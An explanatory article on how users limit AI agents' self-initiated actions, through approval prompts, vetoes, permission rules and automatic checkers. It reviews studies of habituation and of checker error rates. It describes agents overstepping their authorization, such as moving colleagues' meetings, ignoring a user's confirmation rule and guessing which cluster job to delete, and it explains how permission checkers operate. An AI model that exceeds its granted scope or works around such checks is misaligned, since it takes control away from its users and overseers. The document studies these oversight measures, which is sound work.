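# User control over the actions AI agents start on their own

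## Self-initiated actions and the ways a user can limit them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, sending messages, changing calendar entries or running code, and software tools carry them out. Most agents start work when a person types a request. Some now also start when something changes in an inbox or calendar they monitor, or take steps the person never mentioned while working on a task. User control over such actions means the ways the person an agent works for can decide which of them go ahead, and when.

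A self-initiated action is one the agent chooses itself, either with no request active or as an unrequested step in a requested task. For example, an assistant with access to its user's calendar and mail might detect on Tuesday that a budget review with three colleagues, on Thursday at 10:00, overlaps with the user's dentist's appointment. If the user hasn't asked for anything and the assistant moves the review to 15:00, when all four people are free, the move is an action of the first kind. It is of the second kind if the user asks the assistant to book the dentist for Thursday morning, and the assistant makes the booking, finds the overlap it has just created, and moves the review as well.

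### What counts as the agent's own choice

Speaking first is not enough. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, measure an action against the task specification, meaning whatever the current request or a preset automation rule already settles. They call an action proactive when it meets four conditions:

- The system itself introduced something the specification does not entail, such as an occasion to help, a moment to begin, a subgoal, a search for information or a commitment to change something outside.
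- It had a real alternative, such as staying silent.
- It chose on the basis of beliefs about the user's aims, the surroundings and the consequences.
- Its objective included a benefit that the user endorses or that serves a shared task.

An action run by a timer fails this test. If a user has told the assistant to send a list of overlapping appointments every morning at 8:00, the list arrives without a new request, but the user's rule fixed the trigger completely and left the software nothing to decide. The agent's choices of wording or search path within a requested task also fail. Asking a question can pass, because an agent that weighs carrying out a vague request against asking what the user meant is deciding something the request left open.

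That survey includes the fourth condition because its subject is service. The term "self-initiated action" leaves that condition out because a user who wants limits has no reason to exempt an action that benefits somebody else.

Self-initiated actions pose different control problems depending on whether a request is active. When none is, the user is probably busy with something else, and the agent has only standing permissions to rely on. During a requested task, the request gives the agent new permission, but it can be hard to tell how far that permission extends. A request to book a dentist appointment surely implies permission to read the calendar, but it is less clear whether it implies permission to rearrange three colleagues' Thursday schedules. The authorization scope is the set of actions and targets the user has permitted, explicitly or by implication. An overeager action serves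 the user's goal but exceeds that scope. *Position* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) describes the same problem with a model from management research on employees: a core of prescribed duties, a surrounding area where initiative is welcome because mistakes there can be corrected, and overreach beyond that area.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what triggers an agent's search for useful work (a user's request, an outside event or the agent's own review) from whether that work serves the current task or another one. A user's request can therefore lead the agent to work on something unrelated to the request.

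### Four questions inside "how much autonomy"

Deciding how much autonomy an agent should have involves several separate questions. In the calendar case there are at least four: whether the assistant may move the review before the user agrees, whether it may contact the user unprompted about the clash, whether it may widen the task from booking a dentist to rescheduling a meeting, and at what times it may do any of this. One user might welcome a message about every clash but forbid the assistant to change any entry, while another might be glad to find meetings moved but hate the notifications.

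*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 principles from 106 papers, including one on shared control and one on unprompted initiative. It takes a conservative view of initiative, recommending that agents respond by default and keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum.

Some direct evidence suggests that users separate what an agent may perceive from what it may do when an interface lets them. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) built SpotMe, a browser extension that follows a person's screen, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity as they explore a data dashboard. Every 15 seconds it chooses whether to stay silent, ask if help is welcome, or help directly. Sixteen participants could separately set what it perceived, how far it could go, and which kinds of help it could give. Nine of them left all three channels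 of perception on. Of those nine, five allowed direct help, three allowed it only to ask if help was welcome, and one allowed it only to stay silent. Some of them therefore gave the agent wide access without giving it wide permission to act. However, they made these choices after a single 90-minute session on a researcher's computer, and it is unknown what they would choose after a month at their own desks.

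A user can also limit an agent's intervention depth, which is how far it goes unasked. Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels. The assistant can prepare by finding free slots and keeping them ready, suggest by showing the user the 15:00 slot, or execute by moving the review without further confirmation.

### Five kinds of control

An approval prompt shows the user one action the agent proposes and waits for the user to accept or refuse it. For example, a calendar assistant that finds a clash might propose moving Thursday's budget review from 10:00 to 15:00 and sending new invitations to three people. It does nothing until the user answers, so the clash remains if the user is on a plane and can't respond.

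In delegated approval, software called a permission checker, usually a language model, accepts or blocks proposed actions in the user's place. If the agent proposes a calendar change, for example, the user may learn whether the checker allowed it only by looking at the calendar. The user still controls which checker is used and what instructions it follows.

A category rule is a standing setting that allows a whole kind of action, forbids it, or requires the agent to ask first. The user chooses the setting before any clash exists. If the rule for "change events that other people attend" is "forbid", the agent leaves the review where it is, even if moving it would be sensible. If the rule is "allow", the agent moves the review, and it would also move a meeting with the chief executive.

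Frequency settings govern how often, and when, an agent may take initiative or contact the user. Suppose a user allows a calendar assistant to send one message a day, at 17:00. If the assistant notices on Tuesday that two of Thursday's appointments clash, waiting until 17:00 to report it does no harm. But if the clash is at 15:00 on Tuesday, the user learns of it two hours late. The setting also doesn't determine whether the assistant may move appointments, so the user needs a separate control for that.

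A veto stops an announced action that would otherwise go ahead. The assistant announces that it will move the review, and the user has perhaps ten minutes to object. A user who is on a plane and misses the message lands to find the review at 15:00. If the user doesn't respond, an approval prompt blocks the action but a veto lets it go ahead, so two interfaces with nearly the same buttons can produce opposite results. A stop command interrupts work already under way, and may leave the review moved with only two of the three colleagues informed. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that revoking a mandate ends an agent's authority to act for someone, while a shutdown ends its operation, and that different parties can hold these two powers, such as a customer and the vendor who runs the agent.

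### Why one level cannot express "draft freely, never send"

Engineers ranked such arrangements on a single scale long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, describes ten levels, from a human who does the whole job to a computer that decides and acts alone. At one of the middle levels, the computer announces an action in time for the human to stop it. The scale spread well beyond underwater work, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

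*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided the scale by function. A system acquires information, analyses it, selects a decision and implements an action, and designers can automate each of the four to a different degree. The calendar assistant might read appointments and detect overlaps on its own, propose a new time for the user to judge, and leave the user to move the appointment. Separate levels for each function come much closer to what people want to express than a single level does.

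*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) returns to one overall scale, based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Autonomy is therefore a design decision separate from capability. For example, a very capable agent that must consult its user before each step has low autonomy.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do |
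|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; approves any action the agent suggests before it happens |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, pauses the agent, may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles, supplies credentials, signs off consequential actions |
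| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs; has only an emergency off-switch |

No level quite fits an assistant that may draft replies freely but must never send one. Drafting overnight with nobody involved looks like level 5. The ban on sending is stricter than level 1, where the agent may still send a reply once the user approves. Level 4 comes nearest, and in Feng and colleagues' example of it, the user lists in advance which actions need approval. But then the list sets the limits, and the level adds almost nothing to it.

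If a user can allow, ask about or forbid each of six kinds of action (read, draft, send, move, invite, delete), there are 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 possible policies, and a five-point scale can represent only five of them. The options also do not fall in a neat order from less autonomy to more. Tang and colleagues note that asking reduces uncertainty but burdens the user, that suggestions preserve control but can encourage overreliance, and that execution saves effort but raises problems of permission and rollback.

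A single level is still a useful label for comparing products, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, uses the five roles that way. A buyer would need the index's separate entries on user control more than the level. These entries cover which actions need explicit approval, whether one approval covers all following actions, whether the user can revoke it, and how users can watch and stop the agent.

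### Granularity

Granularity is how finely a user can divide up permission. A user can divide it by action, so that drafting and sending require separate permission. A user can also divide it by target, for example by treating their own appointments differently from shared ones. Oh and colleagues describe a developer who lets an agent edit test code on its own but reviews every change to the application itself. Permission can also depend on context. One SpotMe participant wanted the assistant to stay silent unless she was "completely off-base" about the data. Finally, permission can have a time limit, such as until Friday or only during working hours. A rule that uses all four might read: until Friday, move one-to-one meetings with people on my team without asking, if the new slot is on the same day.

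If a coarse setting can only allow or forbid "calendar changes", the user must either accept the risk to the budget review or do without help on trivial entries. Finer settings let the user separate these cases, but either the user has to write down each added distinction or the agent has to guess it.

Tang and colleagues' model of a proactive agent separates what the user has authorized from what the agent believes the user would probably like. A permission ledger records the authorized objects, purposes and actions and when each authorization expires, and only a verified act of consent, change or revocation can alter it. If the user has accepted the last three rescheduled meetings, the agent may grow more confident that the user would welcome a fourth, but it still has no permission to move the meeting without asking. When choosing what to do, the agent first discards every action the ledger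 does not permit, along with any whose probability of severe loss exceeds a set tolerance, and only then compares the remaining actions with staying silent. A large expected benefit therefore cannot justify an unpermitted action, as it could if the model only penalized such actions.

### Limits written as text and limits enforced by code

A user can write "never move a meeting with other attendees unless I confirm" in the assistant's instructions. This works only if the model has the instruction in its context, interprets it correctly and gives it priority over resolving a scheduling conflict. Alternatively, the calendar software can reject any change to an event with more than one attendee unless the user's confirmation comes with it. Without that confirmation, the meeting stays at its original time even if the model repeatedly proposes moving it.

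SpotMe combines both methods. When a user switches off a channel such as speech, the server removes that material before it reaches the model. The model receives the user's other settings as part of its input and is supposed to choose within them. The server then checks the model's decision against the same settings, scales it back if it exceeds them, and records both the original decision and the one it allowed. This record shows how often the model would have exceeded the settings without the server's check.

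Oh and colleagues ran nine models through simulated projects lasting seven to ten days, with simulated users who preferred different depths of intervention for different tasks. The agents had to work out some of those preferences from earlier exchanges. Claude Opus 5 did best, matching the preferred depth 52.4 percent of the time, while the others matched it between 39 and 51 percent of the time. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for these runs. When they varied the amount of reasoning in one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its task scores rose with more reasoning, but its match with users' preferences levelled off.

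A mismatch between an assistant's behavior and the user's preference lowers trust even when the action itself is right. In a companion study, 30 people read week-long logs of an assistant's work. In one log, the user tells the assistant always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The assistant does so on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session in a free slot without asking, then tells the user. Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the assistant switched from respecting the user's preference to ignoring it, and rose by only 1.27 when it switched back.

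Enforcement in code covers only the tools that include the check, and it can test only conditions that a program can evaluate. A program can easily count a meeting's attendees, but that count won't identify a budget review as the one meeting of the month that must not move. Unless the user has marked that meeting in advance, somebody has to look at the particular change before it happens.

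## Approval prompts and how carefully people read them

Most of the evidence on whether people read approval prompts comes from programmers, who may get dozens of permission requests a day from their agents. Some driver-assistance systems also prompt the driver to confirm a lane change.

### What happens at a prompt

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, shows the usual sequence. Suppose the agent has edited a program and its next step is to run the tests. The software around the model first checks the proposed command against the user's standing rules and a built-in list of read-only commands that need no permission. If neither settles the matter, the software pauses and shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and a question asking whether to proceed. The user has up to four answers:

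- "Yes" runs the command once.
- "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule that lets any `npm test` command run unasked in that project, in this session and later ones. For file edits, the equivalent answer lasts only until the session ends.
- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" hands later decisions to a permission checker.
- "No" refuses the command.

The user can add a comment when answering yes or no. If the user refuses with a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and keeps working, perhaps with a different command. Otherwise, a refusal makes the agent stop and wait.

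Refusing a command blocks only that command, but the user may have meant to rule out more. Someone who refuses to let an agent delete a folder might want to keep that folder, or might want nothing deleted at all. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that tools let users distinguish refusing an action from ruling out an approach.

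Users can judge only what the prompt shows them, which is usually the command and not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but, once approved, can run whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

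### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people would notice a dangerous command in an approval prompt. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew it only as a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its permission checker on the same commands.

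The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The checker blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the checker could have stopped each command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the checker alone. Testers added almost nothing in this experiment because they mostly refused commands that the checker would have blocked anyway.

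Testers also refused less often as sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way. There are larger doubts about what the number measures. Anthropic makes the checker and published the result in the announcement that made it the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a disastrous approval would not have harmed them, and a programmer who could lose a real database might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may well read more carefully than usual. The fall from 17 to 5 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each tester met only one planted command. The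 early and late rates therefore come from different people, and those who had reached 50 prompts may have been quick clickers from the start. Finally, Anthropic gave no false-block rate for the experiment, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

A smaller study by a researcher outside Anthropic suggests the opposite. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and a third set rules in advance. The group that decided on each action was best at blocking the seven. Its lead over automated review was only about 5.6 percentage points and may be due to chance,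 but its performance did not collapse as that of Anthropic's testers did.

The two studies differ in ways that might explain this. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts, written in plain language, and had just practised judging examples of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. More than a third of the actions should have been refused, so participants had a reason to keep checking. Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command among many good ones, which is closer to a programmer's ordinary work. Yan's result suggests that people can judge actions one at a time when the prompts are few and readable and refusals are common, but refusals are rare when an agent works well.

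### Habituation

Habituation means responding less to something as it keeps recurring. Computer security researchers studied it for years before agents existed, because people dismissed browser warnings much as they dismiss approval prompts. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) summarizes brain-imaging work in which repeated security warnings produced less and less activity in the part of the brain that processes vision. Habituation to one kind of warning may also carry over to similar ones. Attention recovers after a period without warnings, and changing a warning's appearance slows the decline.

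People may approve a prompt carelessly out of habit or because they don't understand it. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities handle security notifications, notes that some earlier researchers blamed habituation, while others found that people misunderstood the warning or the system behind it. Fewer prompts would help someone who has stopped reading them, but would do little for someone who reads `python3 setup.py` closely and doesn't know what it will do.

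The closest long-term evidence for agents comes from code review, where people accept or reject finished changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on individual lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

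Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this pattern, but they did not measure whether the agents' code was improving. If it was, it would make sense to approve more of it with fewer comments. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of a growing backlog rather than slower reading.

Programmers also report that their attention slips. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent said they look harder at requests they didn't expect. There is some reason to doubt that this selective attention works, since most of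 Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command when they were shown one.

Developers who carefully review the code their agents write may still approve the agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. This gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs,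 which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or the reading of secrets without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

### Commands and plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93 percent in March 2026. Neither rate shows carelessness by itself, since someone who read every prompt perfectly would also approve 97 percent if 97 percent were harmless. Distinguishing careful approvals from reflexive ones required a test with a planted harmful command.

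The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent will do and is written before the work starts. One reason for the difference may be that a plan concerns something the user knows about. A person who asked for a new login page can tell whether the proposed page is what they wanted, but may have no opinion about a shell command needed to build it. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because nothing has been built yet, and it is a normal way to ask for a revision.

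For the same reason, the 39 percent figure doesn't measure safety. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste, and Anthropic didn't plant dangerous steps in plans to see how many people would find them. The figure does show that people engage with plans and will refuse when they can answer the question they're asked.

Plans also help with the mistakes that programmers most often step in to correct. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 54 percent because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent had intervened over a risky or destructive command. A plan can expose a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that planning jointly with the agent was one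 of the main ways they oversaw it.

Approving a plan still leaves many actions undecided. If a calendar assistant proposes to "resolve Thursday's clash", a user can agree without learning that it will move the budget review and write to three colleagues. A more detailed plan would reveal this, but a plan that lists every action amounts to a long approval prompt. No plan can list the steps an agent adds later when something unexpected happens, and those are the self-initiated actions the user may want to control.

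Agents should therefore ask users to approve decisions they can recognize, with the consequences for other people, money and data spelled out. One decision might cover forty commands or only one. The preferences in Wu and colleagues' survey fit this approach. About 65 percent wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested, 59 percent wanted a pause whenever it departed from the original plan, compared with 34 percent of the others. If agents asked for one approval of the plan, then prompted users only about departures from it and irreversible actions, people would see far fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one.

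### How often to ask

Zhou, Roy and colleagues treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. In *When Should Users Check?* (2026), they first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When a result was wrong, people usually went through the same four stages, and each takes time:

- Confirmation: the user judges whether the work so far is right.
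- Diagnosis: if it isn't, the user goes back to the last point they verified and inspects one step after another until they find the first error.
- Correction: the user tells the agent what it should have done.
- Redo: the agent repeats the wrong step and everything after it, up to the checkpoint.

Frequent checks cost more confirmation time but leave less to diagnose and redo. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint is at step *j*. Let *C* be the time for one confirmation, *D* the time to inspect one step, *K* the time for a correction and *R* the time to redo one step. Each step succeeds with probability *p*, and *V*(*x*) is the expected time still needed, with the best choice of later checkpoints, once step *x* is verified. If these times are the same at every step, the expected time is

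*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *p*<sup>*j*−*i*</sup> *V*(*j*) + Σ *p*<sup>*m*−*i*−1</sup>(1 − *p*) [(*m* − *i*)*D* + *K* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* that could be the first to go wrong. The first term is the confirmation itself. The second covers the case where all is well and the work moves on, and the sum covers the cases where the user must find an error and have it repaired. An algorithm works backwards from the last step of the task and picks the checkpoint with the lowest expected time at each point.

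In a hypothetical ten-step task where each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, all ten steps succeed on the first attempt only about 35 percent of the time. Assume also that a confirmation takes 15 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing a step takes 10 seconds. The calculation can leave out correction time because the expected number of errors is the same wherever the checkpoints are.

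If the agent goes wrong at step 3 and the user checks only at the end, the user spends 15 seconds discovering that something is wrong and 9 seconds inspecting steps 1 to 3. The agent then takes 80 seconds to redo steps 3 to 10, and a final confirmation takes 15 seconds, for a total of 119. With an extra checkpoint after step 5, the agent has only steps 3 to 5 to redo, and the total falls to 84 seconds even with one more confirmation. If nothing goes wrong, the extra checkpoint wastes 15 seconds. Averaged over every possible pattern of errors, including new ones during a redo, the schedules compare as follows:

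| Checkpoints after | Expected time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Step 10 only | 107 |
| Steps 2 and 10 | 101 |
| Steps 5 and 10 | 89 |
| Steps 3, 7 and 10 | 93 |
| Every step | 181 |

One check halfway is best, and checking every step is much worse than checking only at the end. This result depends heavily on reliability. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a single check at the end takes an expected 24 seconds, and adding a check at step 5 raises that to 35. Agents are now much more reliable than the ones Zhou and colleagues had in mind, so under the model, fewer interruptions are now better on many tasks if only time matters.

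Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked, in tasks of eight to 16 steps. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end, and the researchers varied the order and placed the errors early, midway or late. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5 percent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They reduced it by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came midway, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints.

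The study's design probably made the checkpoints look slightly better than they are. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of the tasks would have had none. The study also didn't compare the checkpoints with a prompt at every step, which many coding agents offered, although the researchers' simulations suggest this would have been slow.

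A bigger problem is that the model relies on users catching every error. Once a user confirms a step, everything before it counts as correct. In the researchers' own first study, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found the same weakness among 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but not the ones that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they were about as confident on tasks where people tended to miss the defect as on tasks where people tended to find it. If a user misses an error at a checkpoint, confirming the step may stop anyone from looking for the error later. Extra checkpoints could also make each check less reliable, if Anthropic's fall from 17 to 5 percent reflects habituation.

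The model also measures only time. It can account for a wrong item in a shopping cart, which the agent can replace in 20 seconds, but not for the harm done by an email to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

### Pausing where the user has a choice

An agent can pause when it reaches a decision that belongs to the user, rather than at intervals based on time and error rates. Peng, Li and colleagues built such an agent, *Morae* (2025), for blind and low-vision people, who can't easily see on the screen what an agent is choosing for them. In an earlier field study, a participant asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavors tied for the lowest price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others. When the researchers later interviewed participants about such cases, they found that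 95 percent of the time the participants hadn't realized there was a choice.

At each step, Morae's language model writes questions about whether the request is incomplete or whether several options fit it, then answers them using the request, the page and its earlier actions. If the answers show that the user has a choice to make, Morae gathers the relevant details, pauses and presents the options in a form that works with screen readers. If a user requests the cheapest water and only one product has the lowest price, Morae adds it to the cart without asking.

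The researchers tested this on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. Morae made 69.8 percent of the necessary pauses at the right step, and 59.7 percent of all its pauses were correct. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial web agent of the time, made 59.1 percent of the necessary pauses with similar precision. An agent simply told to pause when preferences were unclear made only 18.6 percent. Morae's caution hurt its performance on tasks that needed no pause, where it succeeded 44.8 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for Operator.

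Ten blind and low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and a basic agent on shopping, calendar and document tasks. With Morae they took longer, an average of 129 seconds against 87 with Operator, but they made more choices that matched their preferences (4.03 against 2.98) and completed more tasks. All ten preferred Morae. The group was small, and both the agents and the models behind them have since improved, so the error rates are weak evidence of what is possible now.

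Morae still lets the agent decide whether to ask. A needless pause annoys the user but is at least visible. When the agent misses a choice, no prompt appears, so reading prompts carefully doesn't help. An agent that wrongly infers it has permission to move a meeting could fail in the same way, because it wouldn't ask the user.

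## Software that approves actions for the user

The software around the agent automatically sends certain kinds of proposed action to a permission checker, so the agent doesn't have to notice that it should ask. These actions run only if the checker accepts them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced Claude Code's version, auto mode, in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on one business plan. OpenAI added a checker to its coding agent, Codex, in April, and Alibaba added one to its own, Qwen Code, in May. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced that most other Claude apps would follow the next week. *Permission modes*, in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, now lists auto mode as the usual starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. Most new users who don't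 change the settings therefore delegate approval from their first session.

### How auto mode decides

When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the agent might read several files, edit one, run the tests and upload the change to the team's shared repository. In auto mode, the user's standing rules and the exemption for read-only actions apply as they do before an approval prompt, and most edits inside the project folder also go through without a check. Anthropic exempts these edits to save time and because version control keeps earlier copies for the user to compare. The checker reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, so it would normally examine the test run and the upload.

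The checker receives the user's messages, the agent's actions (apart from simple look-ups) and a file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's own prose, so the agent can't get an action approved by claiming that the user already agreed to it. It also doesn't receive the results that tools return, which may contain misleading text from files or web pages. When Anthropic tried including both, the checker got worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

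Without tool results, a checker can lack the evidence it needs to judge an action. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A checker that receives only the request and the deletion command can't distinguish a job number taken from a list of that user's jobs from one the agent guessed.

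Under its instructions, the checker treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. It compares each action with more than twenty kinds of forbidden action, such as mass deletion, turning off logs or changing shared systems. It then checks whether any exceptions apply, and finally whether the user's words authorize the action. A few kinds of action remain forbidden even if the user authorizes them.

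The check takes one or two stages. In the first, a language model answers yes or no to the action, under instructions to block it when in doubt. If the answer is yes, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Most actions need only the first stage. If the model fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

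After a block, the agent receives a notice, which usually names the rule involved, and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. A mistaken block therefore tends to cause one retry rather than end the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. When a script runs the agent and nobody is there to answer, current versions skip the action and let the agent continue, whereas the March version ended the run.

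An agent can also hand part of its work to a second agent. The second agent receives the first one's instructions where a user's request would normally appear, so everything it does could look authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the handover, then the second agent's actions, then its report.

### Codex and Qwen Code

Codex puts the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. A checker reviews only the agent's requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the checker, whereas with manual approval the user would have been asked about each one. The checker approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative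 four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the Codex checker is an agent. It receives tool results and can run read-only commands to gather missing facts, though it rarely does. In principle, it could look up who owns a job before letting another agent cancel it.

Qwen Code's checker resembles Claude Code's. According to Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, the quick stage takes about 0.3 seconds, and a check takes three to five seconds when the model has to reason. Qwen Code's checker is stricter about third-party tools, because by default it receives only the tool's name. If a user connected a calendar through such a tool, the name would show that the agent was trying to change an event but not which one, so the checker would usually block the change.

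| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a check | Read-only actions and most edits in the project folder | Actions the sandbox allows | Read-only actions and edits in the project folder |
| Checker's main input | User's messages, agent's actions, standing instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages and actions, tool results | User's messages, agent's actions |
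| After repeated blocks | Prompts the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current work after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Prompts the user about the next action after 3 in a row |

### Misses and false blocks

A checker can make two kinds of error, and each has its own rate. In a set of test actions, let *M* be the number of out-of-scope actions the checker lets through and *B* the number it blocks. Let *F* be the number of permitted actions it blocks and *P* the number it lets through. Then

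miss rate = *M* / (*M* + *B*)

false-block rate = *F* / (*F* + *P*)

A checker's miss rate means little without its false-block rate, and vice versa. A checker that blocked 30 percent of actions at random would miss 70 percent of out-of-scope actions and block 30 percent of permitted ones. The two rates add up to about 100 percent for any checker that ignores whether an action is permitted, so a useful checker's total must be well below that.

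In March 2026, Anthropic tested a two-stage approval system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and 52 real overeager actions. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions and let through 6.6 percent of the overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but raised the share of overeager actions let through to 17 percent.

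This trade can make sense because overeager actions are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are overeager. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them, along with about 850 permitted actions. The two stages together would stop about eight, along with 40 permitted actions. Few programmers would accept about 800 extra interruptions to catch one more overeager action, unless that action might destroy something irreplaceable.

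The 17 percent is a rough estimate because it comes from nine misses among 52 actions. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic also drew the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and a checker might miss those more often.

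Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex checker blocked 90.3 percent of artificially constructed overeager actions and approved 99.1 percent of real requests to leave the sandbox. The remaining 0.9 percent isn't quite a false-block rate, because the checker may have been right to refuse some of those requests.

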